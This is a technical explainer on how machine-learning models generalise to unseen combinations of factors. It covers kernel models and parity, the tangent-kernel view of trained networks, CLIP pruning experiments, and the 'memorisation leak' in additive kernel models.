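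Now suppose the answer is a product number, and each combination of colour, size and material has its own number. The copied number is right only if all three factors match, which has probability C(8, 3)/C(12, 3) = 56/220, or about 25%. If the product number depends on all twelve factors and any change alters it, the copied number is never right.

When there are few possible answers, an answer copied from the nearest training example can be right by luck. If the task is to find the last digit of the sum of twelve digits, and the nearest example differs in four of them, the copied answer is right about 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

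Nearest-neighbour matching can also take a vote among several neighbours, so copying only one is a harsh test of the method. On average, 50 training examples differ from the test input in at most five factors. The last column of the table shows how many of these have the right answer on average.

| Factors that jointly determine the answer | Nearest example is right (4 of 12 differ) | Right answers among the 50 |
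|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 30 |
| 3 | 25% | 8 |
| 6 | 3% | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0% | 0 |

When one factor determines the answer, the right answer gets about 30 votes and each of the nine wrong ones gets about two. With three factors, the right answer gets only eight votes, but each wrong product number averages less than one, so the vote is usually still right. With six factors, there is usually no example in range that has the right answer, so voting can't help. Distant neighbours can therefore be useful, but this depends at least as much on the number of factors that jointly determine the answer, called the *interaction order*, as on the distance.

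### Which tasks escape the explosion

A learner that has a separate rule for each factor learns k × v entries instead of whole combinations. For twelve factors with ten values each, that is 120 entries, compared with 10^12 in a full lookup table. Each of those 120 values appears about 100,000 times in the million-example training set.

Seeing every value is not enough. Ten examples can show all 120 values if the first example uses every factor's first value, the second uses every factor's second value, and so on. But each factor then predicts all the others perfectly, so a network could use colour to name the shape, which is the most extreme form of the cow-and-grass problem.

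A better design starts from one combination and changes one factor at a time. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, analyse such training sets for factors with two values, where changing each of k factors once takes 1 + k combinations. For twelve factors, that is 13 combinations out of 4,096. With ten values per factor, the same design needs 1 + 12 × 9 = 109 out of a trillion. Their theorem describes what a network's internal representation must look like if the network generalises from such sets, but it doesn't show that training will produce that representation.

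A *conjunction* is a set of particular values for two or more factors, but not all of them, such as "red and square". A given conjunction of t values appears in about N/v^t examples, however many other factors there are. In the million-example training set, each pair of values appears about 10,000 times, each triple about 1,000 times, and each set of six values about once.

Elberg and colleagues proved an upper bound on the chance that a random training set misses at least one conjunction of a given size. For triples in this example, the bound is below 10^(−400). For conjunctions of five values, the same formula gives about 3,600 missing out of 79 million, and for six values it gives more than a third missing. So the number of combinations again outgrows the training set at about six values, even though the set contains every triple many times over.

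If someone can choose the examples, far fewer than a million are needed. Engineers who test software have the same problem, because a program with many settings has too many combinations to try. They use *covering arrays*, which are lists of tests in which every conjunction of t values appears at least once. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, give a short proof that these lists can be small. A random test contains a particular conjunction with probability 1/v^t, and there are C(k, t) × v^t conjunctions, so the expected number missing from N random tests is

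C(k, t) × v^t × (1 − 1/v^t)^N.

The number of missing conjunctions in any list is a whole number, so if the average across lists of a given length is below 1, at least one of those lists misses nothing. For all pairs of values among ten-valued factors, the average falls below 1 at about 875 tests with twelve factors and about 1,017 with 24. Doubling the number of factors raises the number of combinations from 10^12 to 10^24 but the number of tests by only 16%. The required number of tests grows with the logarithm of k, the number of factors, because each test contains many conjunctions at once (66 pairs with twelve factors and 276 with 24).

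The number of tests grows much faster with the interaction order t, because t is now the exponent instead of the number of factors. For twelve factors, the formula gives about 12,300 tests for all triples and about 20.6 million for all conjunctions of six values. If t stays fixed, even a very large system needs a manageable number of tests. One of Sarkar and Colbourn's examples has 54 factors with three values each, which give about 6 × 10^25 combinations and 18.8 billion conjunctions of six values. They show that 13,162 tests can contain all of these conjunctions.

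There is some evidence that real systems have a low interaction order. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) refers to empirical studies in which testing all conjunctions of four to six values came close to exhaustive testing in some cases. Faults in those systems presumably seldom depend on more than six settings at once. But a tester has an easier job than a learner, because the tester only needs the fault to occur once, whereas the learner has to work out which of the many values in an example were responsible for the answer. Elberg and colleagues assume, without proving, that a learner can recover the underlying factors once it has seen all conjunctions of a certain size.

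Trained networks can fall between the lookup table and the separate rules. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained networks from scratch on artificial scenes with several objects, where the task includes recognising which colour belongs to which shape. With little training data, the networks recognised the individual colours and shapes of new objects but not which ones belonged together. Once the training data covered enough of the possible objects, they could do both, whereas a lookup table needs every object. But if a network must be trained on some fixed share of the possible objects, however small, the amount of data it needs still grows exponentially with the number of factors.

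The growth in combinations is therefore a serious obstacle when a learner needs examples of whole combinations, even if the task is simple, or when the answer depends on many factors jointly. In the second case, if the answers are arbitrary, like the product numbers, no learner can work out the ones it has not seen. If they follow a rule, like the last digit of a sum, a learner that finds the rule can answer everything, but similar examples help it very little.

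The same count can also be evidence against memorisation. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to write a few sentences on a random topic, using k randomly chosen language skills such as metaphor or a particular kind of argument. A list of 1,000 skills has more than 10^12 subsets of five, too many for any training text to contain them all. The study used only 101 skills and 100 topics, but this still gives about 7.9 billion tasks with five skills. Yu and colleagues estimated that, at k = 5, at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers combined skills and a topic that had not appeared together in its training data.

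This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just retrieving stored passages. It's weaker evidence about high interaction orders, because a writer can handle some of the skills separately and join the results. The length limit makes that harder (one task requires three skills in at most two sentences) but probably doesn't rule it out.

### When some combinations are much more common

In real data, some values are more common than others, so far fewer combinations are needed to cover most of the data. Suppose each of the twelve factors takes its most common value 90% of the time and its other nine values equally often the rest of the time. The combination of all twelve most common values then makes up 28% of the data, and the 5,455 combinations with at most two uncommon values make up 89%.

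A million training examples from this source would contain fewer than 100,000 of the trillion combinations, but those would account for about 92% of new examples from it. A lookup table could therefore score about 92% on an in-distribution test and still lack entries for almost all possible combinations. A compositional test set removes this advantage by leaving out the common combinations the table has stored.

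Uneven data can also leave out pairs that uniform data would cover. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* includes a matrix of nouns and adjectives from LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and reports that most of the cells are empty. In a small extract from the matrix, plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or absent.

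The paper attributes the gaps to a combinatorial explosion and argues that most combinations will stay underrepresented however large the dataset becomes. Counting supports this for combinations of many attributes, but not for pairs. Even 10,000 nouns and 1,000 adjectives form only ten million pairs, so 400 million captions with one random pair each would contain each pair about 40 times on average. The missing pairs are better explained by what people photograph and how they describe it.

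Some of the empty cells don't matter, because they stand for pairs, such as "electric cheese", that people have little reason to photograph. The paper doesn't give the percentage of empty cells or explain how the matrix was built, so it is hard to tell how many of the missing pairs a network would need. A pair can also be missing from the captions but present in the images, because a caption may call a tiny seat a "small chair" or not mention its size.

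More data of the same kind would only slowly fill in the plausible pairs that really are missing. A pair that occurs once in ten billion captions has about a 4% chance of appearing in a collection of 400 million, and a collection ten times as large would raise that to only 33%. Someone who searched specifically for pictures of tiny seats could fill that gap with a handful of images.

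## What a learner that relies on similar examples cannot do

With a dozen factors, the training set almost never contains the exact combination in a new input, so nearest-neighbour matching has to take its answer from similar examples. This works only under the *smoothness assumption* that when two inputs x and x′ are close, the right answers f(x) and f(x′) are also close.

A *kernel model* makes the same assumption but blends many examples instead of copying one. Its output is

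f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are training examples, the *kernel* K measures similarity, and training chooses the constant b and the weights α. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as they move apart. The *width* of the curve determines how far each example's influence reaches. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, describe such a model as a layer of template matchers, because it compares the input with every stored example and adds up the scores.

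### How the need for data grows with dimension

Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, start from a standard result about learners that average the answers of nearby examples. With n examples, d input dimensions and width σ, the expected error (leaving out noise that no learner could predict) is about

C₁/(nσ^d) + C₂σ⁴,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is large when the width is small, because too few examples are in range for the noise in their answers to cancel out. The second is large when the width is large, because the average then includes examples whose right answers really are different. The best compromise is a width proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), and the error then falls as n^(−4/(4+d)).

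| Dimensions (d) | Extra data needed to halve the error | Data needed to match 1,000 examples in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 1,000 |
| 6 | 5.7 times | 1 million |
| 11 | 13 times | 1 billion |
| 16 | 32 times | 1 trillion |

The amount of data needed to reach a given error therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, just as the number of combinations grows with the number of factors.

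Matching can work on photographs with a million pixels because the pixels don't vary independently. If they did, this formula would make matching hopeless. Pictures of a single object on a turntable differ only in the object's angle, so they lie along a curve, however many pixels they have. Bengio and colleagues point out that when data lie on a smooth surface of low dimension, only the surface's dimension matters in the formula. This helps less when there are many factors, because each continuous factor that varies freely adds a dimension to the surface.

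Bengio and LeCun argue that the difficulty of learning a function depends more on how much it varies than on how many variables it has. A function of one variable that goes up and down often can be harder to learn than a function of many variables that changes slowly. If the right answer switches between two classes 1,000 times along some straight line, a Gaussian kernel model needs at least 500 Gaussians to represent the switches.

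### Parity by hand

The *parity* of a string of bits (0s and 1s) is even if the string contains an even number of 1s, and odd otherwise. Like the last digit of a sum, it depends on every factor, and changing any one bit changes the answer. With three bits there are eight strings:

| Parity | Strings |
|---|---|
| Even | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| Odd | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

Suppose the training set contains every three-bit string except 111. The nearest neighbours of 111 are 110, 101 and 011, which each differ from it in one bit. All three have an even number of 1s, so nearest-neighbour matching predicts "even", but 111 is odd. The same thing happens whichever string we hold out, because changing one bit always flips the parity. The learner gets the held-out string wrong every time, even though it has seen the other seven and the rule is just to count the 1s and check whether the total is even.

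Letting more distant examples vote doesn't help. Write +1 for even and −1 for odd, and let γ be the Gaussian similarity of two strings that differ in one bit, which is a number between 0 and 1. Strings that differ in two bits then have similarity γ², and strings that differ in three have γ³. The weighted vote on 111 is

3γ − 3γ² + γ³ = 1 − (1 − γ)³,

which is positive for every width, so the answer is always "even". Choosing the weights so that the model reproduces all seven known answers exactly makes things worse. With b = 0, the output for 111 is then (1 + γ)³ − 1. If γ = 0.5, that is about +2.4, when the right answer is −1.

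Bengio and colleagues report that a support vector machine, a widely used kernel classifier, can likewise fit the training strings perfectly yet predict the wrong parity for new strings. They call this an artefact that appears only when the training set is a suitable size relative to the number of possible strings. In a sparser training set, the nearest example may differ from the new string in two bits and so have the same parity, in which case matching gives the right answer by accident.

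### Why Gaussians need so many examples

Bengio and colleagues proved that a kernel model with Gaussians of equal width centred on the bit strings needs at least 2^(d−1) nonzero weights to get the parity of all 2^d strings of d bits right. Each of these weights belongs to a stored example, so the learner needs at least 4 examples for three bits, 524,288 for 20 and over 500 million for 30.

The proof first shows that a model without the constant b needs a Gaussian on every string, with a positive weight on even strings and a negative weight on odd strings. With a single bit, the output for the string 0 is α₀ + γα₁, which must be positive, and the output for the string 1 is α₁ + γα₀, which must be negative. Since γ is less than 1, α₀ must be positive and α₁ must be negative.

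The argument extends to longer strings by pairing each string that ends in 0 with the string that differs only in its last bit. On the half of the strings that end in 0, the two Gaussians in a pair have the same shape, but the one centred on the string ending in 1 is scaled down by γ. The model on this half is therefore a parity model for d − 1 bits in which each pair has the weight α₀ + γα₁, and these weights must have the signs of the shorter parity problem. On the other half, the weights are α₁ + γα₀ and must have the opposite signs. Each pair therefore repeats the one-bit problem, so no weight can be zero.

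Including the constant b reduces the number of Gaussians needed by at most half. Every string has the same set of distances to all the others, so equal Gaussians on all the strings add up to a constant. We can therefore replace b by adding the same amount to every weight. Now suppose that fewer than 2^(d−1) weights were nonzero before this change. There are 2^(d−1) even strings and 2^(d−1) odd ones, so at least one string of each kind had weight zero. After the change these two strings have equal weights, but we showed in the first part of the proof that their weights must have opposite signs.

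No better bound is possible. For three bits, a weight of 1 on each of the four even strings gives each even string a total of 1 + 3γ² and each odd string a total of 3γ + γ³. The even total is larger by (1 − γ)³, so a suitable negative b separates the two groups.

The theorem applies only to models that give the right answer on every string, so it sets no minimum number of Gaussians for a model that is right 90% of the time. The minimum also depends on where the Gaussians are centred. Bengio and colleagues note that d + 1 Gaussians are enough if their centres can be anywhere, which for 20 bits means 21 instead of 524,288. One way is to place them along the diagonal from 00…0 to 11…1, where a Gaussian's value depends only on how many 1s a string contains. But to choose those centres, a learner has to discover that the answer depends on the number of 1s, which is most of the rule.

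The theorem depends most on the measure of similarity. A kernel that compared the parities of two strings would solve the whole task from one example, because the answer is already built into it. Less extreme choices also help. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, studied kernels that compare small patches of the input and sum the results. When the right answer is also a sum of functions of patches no larger than the kernel's, the error falls at a rate that depends on the kernel's patch size and not on the size of the whole input. Their main derivation uses non-rigorous methods from physics, although simulations agree with it. These kernels don't help with parity, because parity isn't a sum of functions of small patches.

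### The claim that trained networks are similarity matchers

A deep network does not use a fixed Gaussian kernel, so the parity theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that it is a similarity matcher all the same ("kernel machine" is another name for a kernel model). The argument follows the effect of one training example on the answer to another input. During gradient descent, each example xᵢ moves the network's weights so as to improve its own answer. This also changes the output y(x) for a different input x, to the extent that both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. The *tangent kernel* measures this overlap:

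Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ).

Here ∇y(x) lists the effect that a tiny change in each weight would have on the output for x, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the updates are very small, the output for x changes at the rate

dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ),

where L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output as the initial output plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Domingos calls the accumulated similarity the *path kernel*.

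In the two-weight model of cows and camels, for example, the list for each picture consists of its shape signal and its background signal. The list is (1, −3) for a cow on sand, (1, 3) for a cow on grass and (−1, −3) for a camel on sand. The similarity between a cow on sand and a cow on grass is 1 × 1 + (−3) × 3 = −8, while the similarity between a cow on sand and a camel on sand is 1 × (−1) + (−3) × (−3) = 8. The 95 camels on sand therefore push the answer for a new cow on sand towards "camel". In this model, using the background shortcut is the same as matching pictures by a similarity measure that depends mostly on background.

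Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect memorise the training data and match new inputs to it, and he doubted that they discover new representations. This would explain why their performance can drop quickly as inputs move away from the training data. But he also pointed out that distant inputs can have similar gradients, as the peaks of a sine wave do, so a path kernel, which compares gradients, can avoid some of the limits of a Gaussian kernel.

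Some objections to Domingos's formula are formal and look repairable. Its weights α depend on the test input, as Domingos acknowledges, whereas an ordinary kernel model uses the same weights for every input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and note that only the rate of change of the network's output at each moment is exactly a kernel model. Real training also takes steps of finite size. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, showed that these steps depart noticeably from the smooth path in the theorem. They also derived an exact kernel form for classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the formula to the average output of networks trained on random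 batches, including with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.

The more serious objection is that the kernel itself changes during training. In extremely wide networks with suitable starting weights and small steps, the tangent kernel stays almost fixed, so training amounts to fitting a kernel model whose similarity measure was set before it saw any data. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested how well this describes ordinary networks. They trained image classifiers normally for a while, then froze the tangent kernel and continued training with that kernel alone. Freezing it after three or four passes through the data gave at most a third of the error of freezing it at the start. Freezing it after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes gave about the same error as normal training. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*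 (2019) similarly reports that a kernel method using the kernel from the end of training generalises about as well as the network. So a trained network can fairly be described as a similarity matcher, but training has created much of what makes the similarity useful.

Parity shows how large the difference can be. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) considered strings of n bits, written as plus or minus. The label is the parity of k of those bits, where k is odd, and the learner doesn't know which k bits are relevant. In half the examples, all the bits are random. In the other half, the relevant bits are all plus or all minus, so each of them agrees with the label. Daniely and Malach proved that a weighted sum of any features fixed in advance fails for some choice of relevant bits, unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially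 with k. A network with one hidden layer can learn every such task by gradient descent. Its first update strengthens the connections to the relevant bits, because only those correlate with the label. Some hidden units then respond to the sum of the relevant bits, and later updates combine these units to compute parity. This is much like moving the Gaussians to the diagonal.

*A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) reports an experiment with parity labels on structured inputs in which a network reached 100% test accuracy while methods with a fixed kernel or random features failed. The network also failed when its hidden units were frozen after one update, but succeeded when they were frozen after two.

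These successes depend on the data, because a network can learn a better measure of similarity only if the data contain a signal that gradient descent can follow. The guarantee of Daniely and Malach covers only cases with very few relevant bits (k can be at most about the tenth root of n), and half of their examples indicate which bits those are. If all the strings are equally likely, no single bit correlates with the parity of several bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) cites earlier proofs that parities are hard for gradient-based training in general.

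Domingos's formula therefore does not show whether a network memorises, because it holds for any network trained by sufficiently small gradient steps, including one that has learned the exact rule for parity. Courtois and colleagues found networks of both kinds. The networks extrapolated perfectly on simple tasks, but when the task was to recover a shape from its outline, they failed on shapes too different from those in training.

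### Testing the similarity explanation on CLIP

Experiments can test whether a particular network succeeds because its test examples resemble its training examples. CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from captioned web images to match pictures with text, and can then classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. It does surprisingly well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of the objects in ImageNet, while networks trained on ImageNet's photographs do much worse. CLIP's advantage could come from genuine generalisation or from very similar sketches in its web data.

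In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first checked whether CLIP's accuracy on an image depends on how similar the nearest training image is. They measured similarity with the internal representations of another CLIP model, on a scale where 1 means identical. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained near-duplicates.

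Unusual sketches may be harder for other reasons, so this correlation doesn't prove that the similar images cause the success. To test this, the researchers removed the similar images and retrained CLIP. They started with about 200 million deduplicated images from LAION-400M, plus the ImageNet training photographs. For each test sketch, they found the closest match in ImageNet and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that match. This left each sketch's nearest training image no closer for CLIP than for a network trained on ImageNet. They did the same for ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and for four sets of photographs.

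| Training data | Images removed | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | none | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Accuracy on the sketches fell by about five points, to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14% on the sketches if it followed the usual relation between the two accuracies. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that very similar images contribute to CLIP's performance but are not the main reason for it.

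The experiment is strong evidence against CLIP copying its answer from the single closest image, but weaker evidence against matching in general, because a matcher can also combine many moderately similar examples. Pruning equalised the similarity of the closest image, but for sketches, the pruned web data still had about 68 times as many images just below the similarity limit as ImageNet did. Sketches of other objects also remained in the training data.

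*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, removed renditions from the training data altogether. The team trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions and found that at least 6.4% of the images in the most heavily pruned 2023 dataset were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had identified as photographs. On test sets cleaned in the same way, this model scored 17.8% on renditions and 39.7% on photographs, while a CLIP model trained on an equally large random sample of the web data scored 39.6% and 37.0%. Replacing 13 million of the photograph-trained model's images with renditions raised its score on renditions to 40.8%.

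Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) say this directly challenges the 2023 conclusion. But the two results are compatible if CLIP needs to see sketches in training but not a sketch of every object. It might recognise a sketch of a dog by combining what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, a possibility the 2023 paper did not rule out.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with smaller CLIP models in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. All the models were trained on photographs of every class, and the test used sketches of a held-out group of classes. The other styles in the table are clipart, infographics, paintings and quick doodles.

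| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the held-out sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of every class, including the held-out ones | 44.3% |

Training on sketches of other classes did not help, but training on a variety of other styles did. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut. The classes with sketches in training were also possible answers in the test, so a model could learn that a sketch always belongs to one of those classes. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers, accuracy with the four other styles rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. This closed about 70% of the gap between the model trained only on photographs and the one trained on sketches of every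 class. But the replacement sketches came from a different collection, which may explain part of the gain.

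## How networks add up memorised parts of examples

A kernel model blends many stored examples, so its answer for a new combination can draw on some examples for the colour and others for the shape. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked out the exact limits of this blending. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share, so a red square is as similar to a red circle as to a blue square. This removes other clues, such as a likeness between two shades of red, so the model can generalise only by recombining values. The assumption holds for inputs that mark each value with its own unit, and a very wide network with random weights preserves it from layer to layer.

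### One stored value for each part

With two factors, the similarity between two inputs is κ₀ if they share no values, κ₁ if they share one, and κ₂ if they are identical. We can write this similarity as a sum: κ₀, plus κ₁ − κ₀ for each shared value, plus a further κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀ if both values match.

A kernel model's answer is a weighted sum of similarities, so we can regroup the sum in the same steps. The training examples that share the input's first value contribute an amount that depends only on that value, f₁. Those that share its second value contribute f₂. The last step contributes something only if the training set contains the input's exact combination. Leaving out a constant, the answer is therefore

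f = f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂ on training combinations, and f = f₁ + f₂ on new ones.

The f₁₂ term lets the model fit any training answers, even random ones, but adds nothing for a new combination.

With more factors, the answer is the sum of one stored value for each conjunction in the input that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*. In the running example, the network trained on red squares on grass, blue squares on grass and red circles on sand. For a red square on sand, a kernel model adds its stored values for "red", "square", "sand", "red and square" and "red and sand". It has no stored value for "square and sand" or for all three together.

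### Sums, rankings and equivalence

A model of this kind can learn to add two symbols that each stand for a hidden number, because f₁ and f₂ only have to store the numbers. It can also learn to compare items by rank, because it can store a rank for each item and subtract one rank from another. After training on A > B and B > C, it can then infer that A > C.

*Transitive equivalence* looks very similar, but the model can't learn it. Suppose six items belong to two hidden groups, A, B, C and D, E, F, and the task is to decide whether two items belong to the same group. Training shows that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E, E matches F, and B does not match E. These facts settle the other ten pairs. If a positive output means "same group", four of those ten require

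- f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0, because these pairs match
- f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0, because these pairs do not.

The first line adds up to a positive total, and the second to a negative one. But both totals contain the same four numbers, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong, whatever the weights. This is the parity problem again, with hidden groups in place of bits.

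A network may not learn to use a sum even when one would work. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on neighbouring pairs from an ordered set of seven images. When the order stayed fixed throughout training, the networks could also rank pairs they had not seen. They did better on pairs that were further apart, as would be expected if they were subtracting ranks. In another version, the order changed with every example, and the input listed the neighbouring pairs with their labels. The networks then learned to find the matching pair in the list and copy its label. They failed on non-neighbouring pairs, except those that included the first or last item. Networks trained on linear regression problems beforehand did learn to rank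 the items.

### The memorisation leak

Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition task has two factors with nine values each, standing for the numbers from −4 to 4. In the smallest training set, at least one of the two numbers is always 0. The model is trained on 17 of the 81 pairs, including 2 + 0 and 0 + 3, and is then tested on sums such as 2 + 3.

It fits 2 + 0 = 2 exactly, but stores part of the answer in f₁(2) and the rest in f₁₂(2, 0), which is no use for new pairs. The split depends on how much a single shared value adds to the similarity, compared with sharing both. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the *salience* of a single factor:

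S = (κ₁ − κ₀) / (κ₂ − κ₀).

Each of the two factors has salience S, and their conjunction has the remaining 1 − 2S. If the representation keeps the factors completely separate, S is 0.5.

Suppose S = 0.4, so the conjunction has 0.2. Only one training example, 2 + 0, has 2 as its first number, and its weight contributes to f₁(2) and f₁₂(2, 0) in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2. The model therefore stores 1.33 in f₁(2) and 0.67 in f₁₂(2, 0). In the same way, it stores 2 in f₂(3) and 1 in f₁₂(0, 3). Its answer to 2 + 3 is 1.33 + 2 = 3.33, although it fits every training example exactly. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the *memorisation leak*.

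More varied training data reduce the leak. Let p be the number of values of each factor that the training set pairs with every value of the other factor (in the example above, only 0, so p = 1). Each remaining value then appears in p training examples. All p of them feed f₁, but each conjunction gets only one. Every new answer is the right answer multiplied by

m = pS / (pS + 1 − 2S) = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

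The proof assumes that the nine numbers average zero, and so do the p numbers.

| p | Training pairs, of 81 | m if S = 0.4 | Answer to 2 + 3 | m if S = 0.25 | Answer to 2 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.86 | 4.29 | 0.60 | 3.00 |

The choice of p values in the training set makes no difference. Pairing everything with −4 and 4 gives the same m as pairing everything with −1 and 1, although in the second case the model has to extrapolate to larger numbers. This is surprising, because extrapolation usually seems harder than interpolation.

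### Why very deep random networks become lookup tables

Salience depends on the network. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that in a very wide network of ReLU units with random weights, S falls to zero as the number of layers grows. (Training adjusts only the final readout in this setting.) The proof follows the similarity u of two inputs through the layers, on a scale where identical inputs have u = 1. One layer changes u to

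u + (√(1 − u²) − u arccos u) / π.

The similarity between identical inputs stays at 1, and the similarity between all other pairs moves towards 1. S = 1 − e₁/e₀, where e₁ is the gap between 1 and the similarity of inputs that share one value, and e₀ is the gap for inputs that share nothing.

When a gap e is small, the formula implies that each layer raises 1/√e by about 0.15, regardless of e. Both 1/√e₁ and 1/√e₀ therefore grow without limit while the difference between them stays bounded, so the ratio of the two gaps tends to 1 and S tends to 0. (Lippl and Stachenfeld finish the proof differently, using an inequality they checked on a plot.) In the limit, sharing one value makes two inputs no more similar than sharing none. The model is then a lookup table that fits every training example but stores nothing that applies to a new combination.

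If the input keeps two factors separate, S starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.43 after one layer, 0.38 after two and 0.34 after three. For p = 1, m falls from 1 to 0.74, 0.60 and 0.51. The decline then slows, so a real network won't reach the limit, but a few random layers already cause a substantial leak.

### When the context becomes a shortcut

Shortcuts can appear in very small training sets. Suppose a kernel model has S = 0.4, inputs that share nothing have zero similarity, and the task is to output +1 for blue and −1 for red. After training on a red square and a blue square, the model outputs 0.67 for a blue circle, which has the correct sign. Adding a red circle to the training set lowers this to 0.47. In two of the three training examples, the square is blue or the circle is red, so a circular shape now pushes the output towards red.

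The effect can be strong enough to reverse every answer. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's *context-dependence* task, an input has a context with two values and two features with six values each. Half of each feature's values indicate category 1 and half indicate category 2. The right answer is the category indicated by feature 1 in the first context and by feature 2 in the second. The test uses combinations in which feature 1 indicates category 2 and feature 2 indicates category 1. The three versions of the task differ in how many of these combinations the training set leaves out.

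| Version | Feature pairs left out, of 36 | Training combinations, of 72 | Context alone is right in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-3 | 9 | 54 | 2/3 |
| CD-2 | 4 | 64 | 9/16 |
| CD-1 | 1 | 70 | 18/35 |

In CD-3, two-thirds of the training examples in the first context belong to category 1, and two-thirds of those in the second belong to category 2. A model can therefore classify two-thirds of the examples by context alone and memorise the rest as full conjunctions, much as a network can identify most cows by the grass around them and memorise the exceptions. This strategy scores 0% on the test combinations because the correct category is always the one that was less common in that context during training.

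The model can also solve the task correctly, because every pairing of a context with a feature value appears in training. It can store an answer for each pairing where the feature matters and zero for the others. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that each kernel model scored either 100% or 0% on a given version. In CD-3, models succeeded only if pairs of values had a high salience compared with single values. The models that failed had much larger weights on the context and on the full conjunctions. A much wider range of models succeeded in CD-1 and CD-2, where the context predicts the answer only slightly better than chance.

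Addition therefore works best with a representation in which single factors have all the salience, while the context task needs pairs of factors to have some. Depth and the type of nonlinear unit both change the salience, so a small design choice can determine whether a model scores 100% or 0%. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this is why studies have found conflicting evidence on whether representations that separate the factors help with new combinations.

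### How well trained networks fit the theory

To test whether the theory describes ordinary trained networks, Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced each factor value with a class of images. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits. They also trained ResNets (deep convolutional networks with connections that skip layers) and vision transformers (which divide an image into patches) on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network received two or three images at once, in separate channels, and they varied how far apart the images were.

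On both tasks, adding up stored values for the conjunctions seen in training predicted the networks' average answers on new combinations very well. For convolutional networks on the context task, this sum generally explained over 95% of the variation, although the fit was worse when the digits were close together. These networks could in principle have computed something quite different from a sum.

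On addition, answers to new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as expected from the leak, with more scatter for ResNets and vision transformers. Moving the images apart raises S in a convolutional network, because its small filters then mix them less. This reduced the shrinkage, though much less in vision transformers. More varied training data also helped, but adding fully connected layers made convolutional networks worse on new pairs. On the context task, all three kinds of network scored better than chance on CD-1 and CD-2 and worse than chance on CD-3.

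Some predictions failed. Convolutional networks with p = 4 shrank their answers more when the training set required extrapolation, which should have made no difference. The clearest mismatch was in fully connected ReLU networks that learned their own features. After training on all pairs that included −4 or 4, they added new pairs perfectly, with no leak. When the training pairs were those that included −2 or 2 instead, the networks were perfect only on numbers between −2 and 2.

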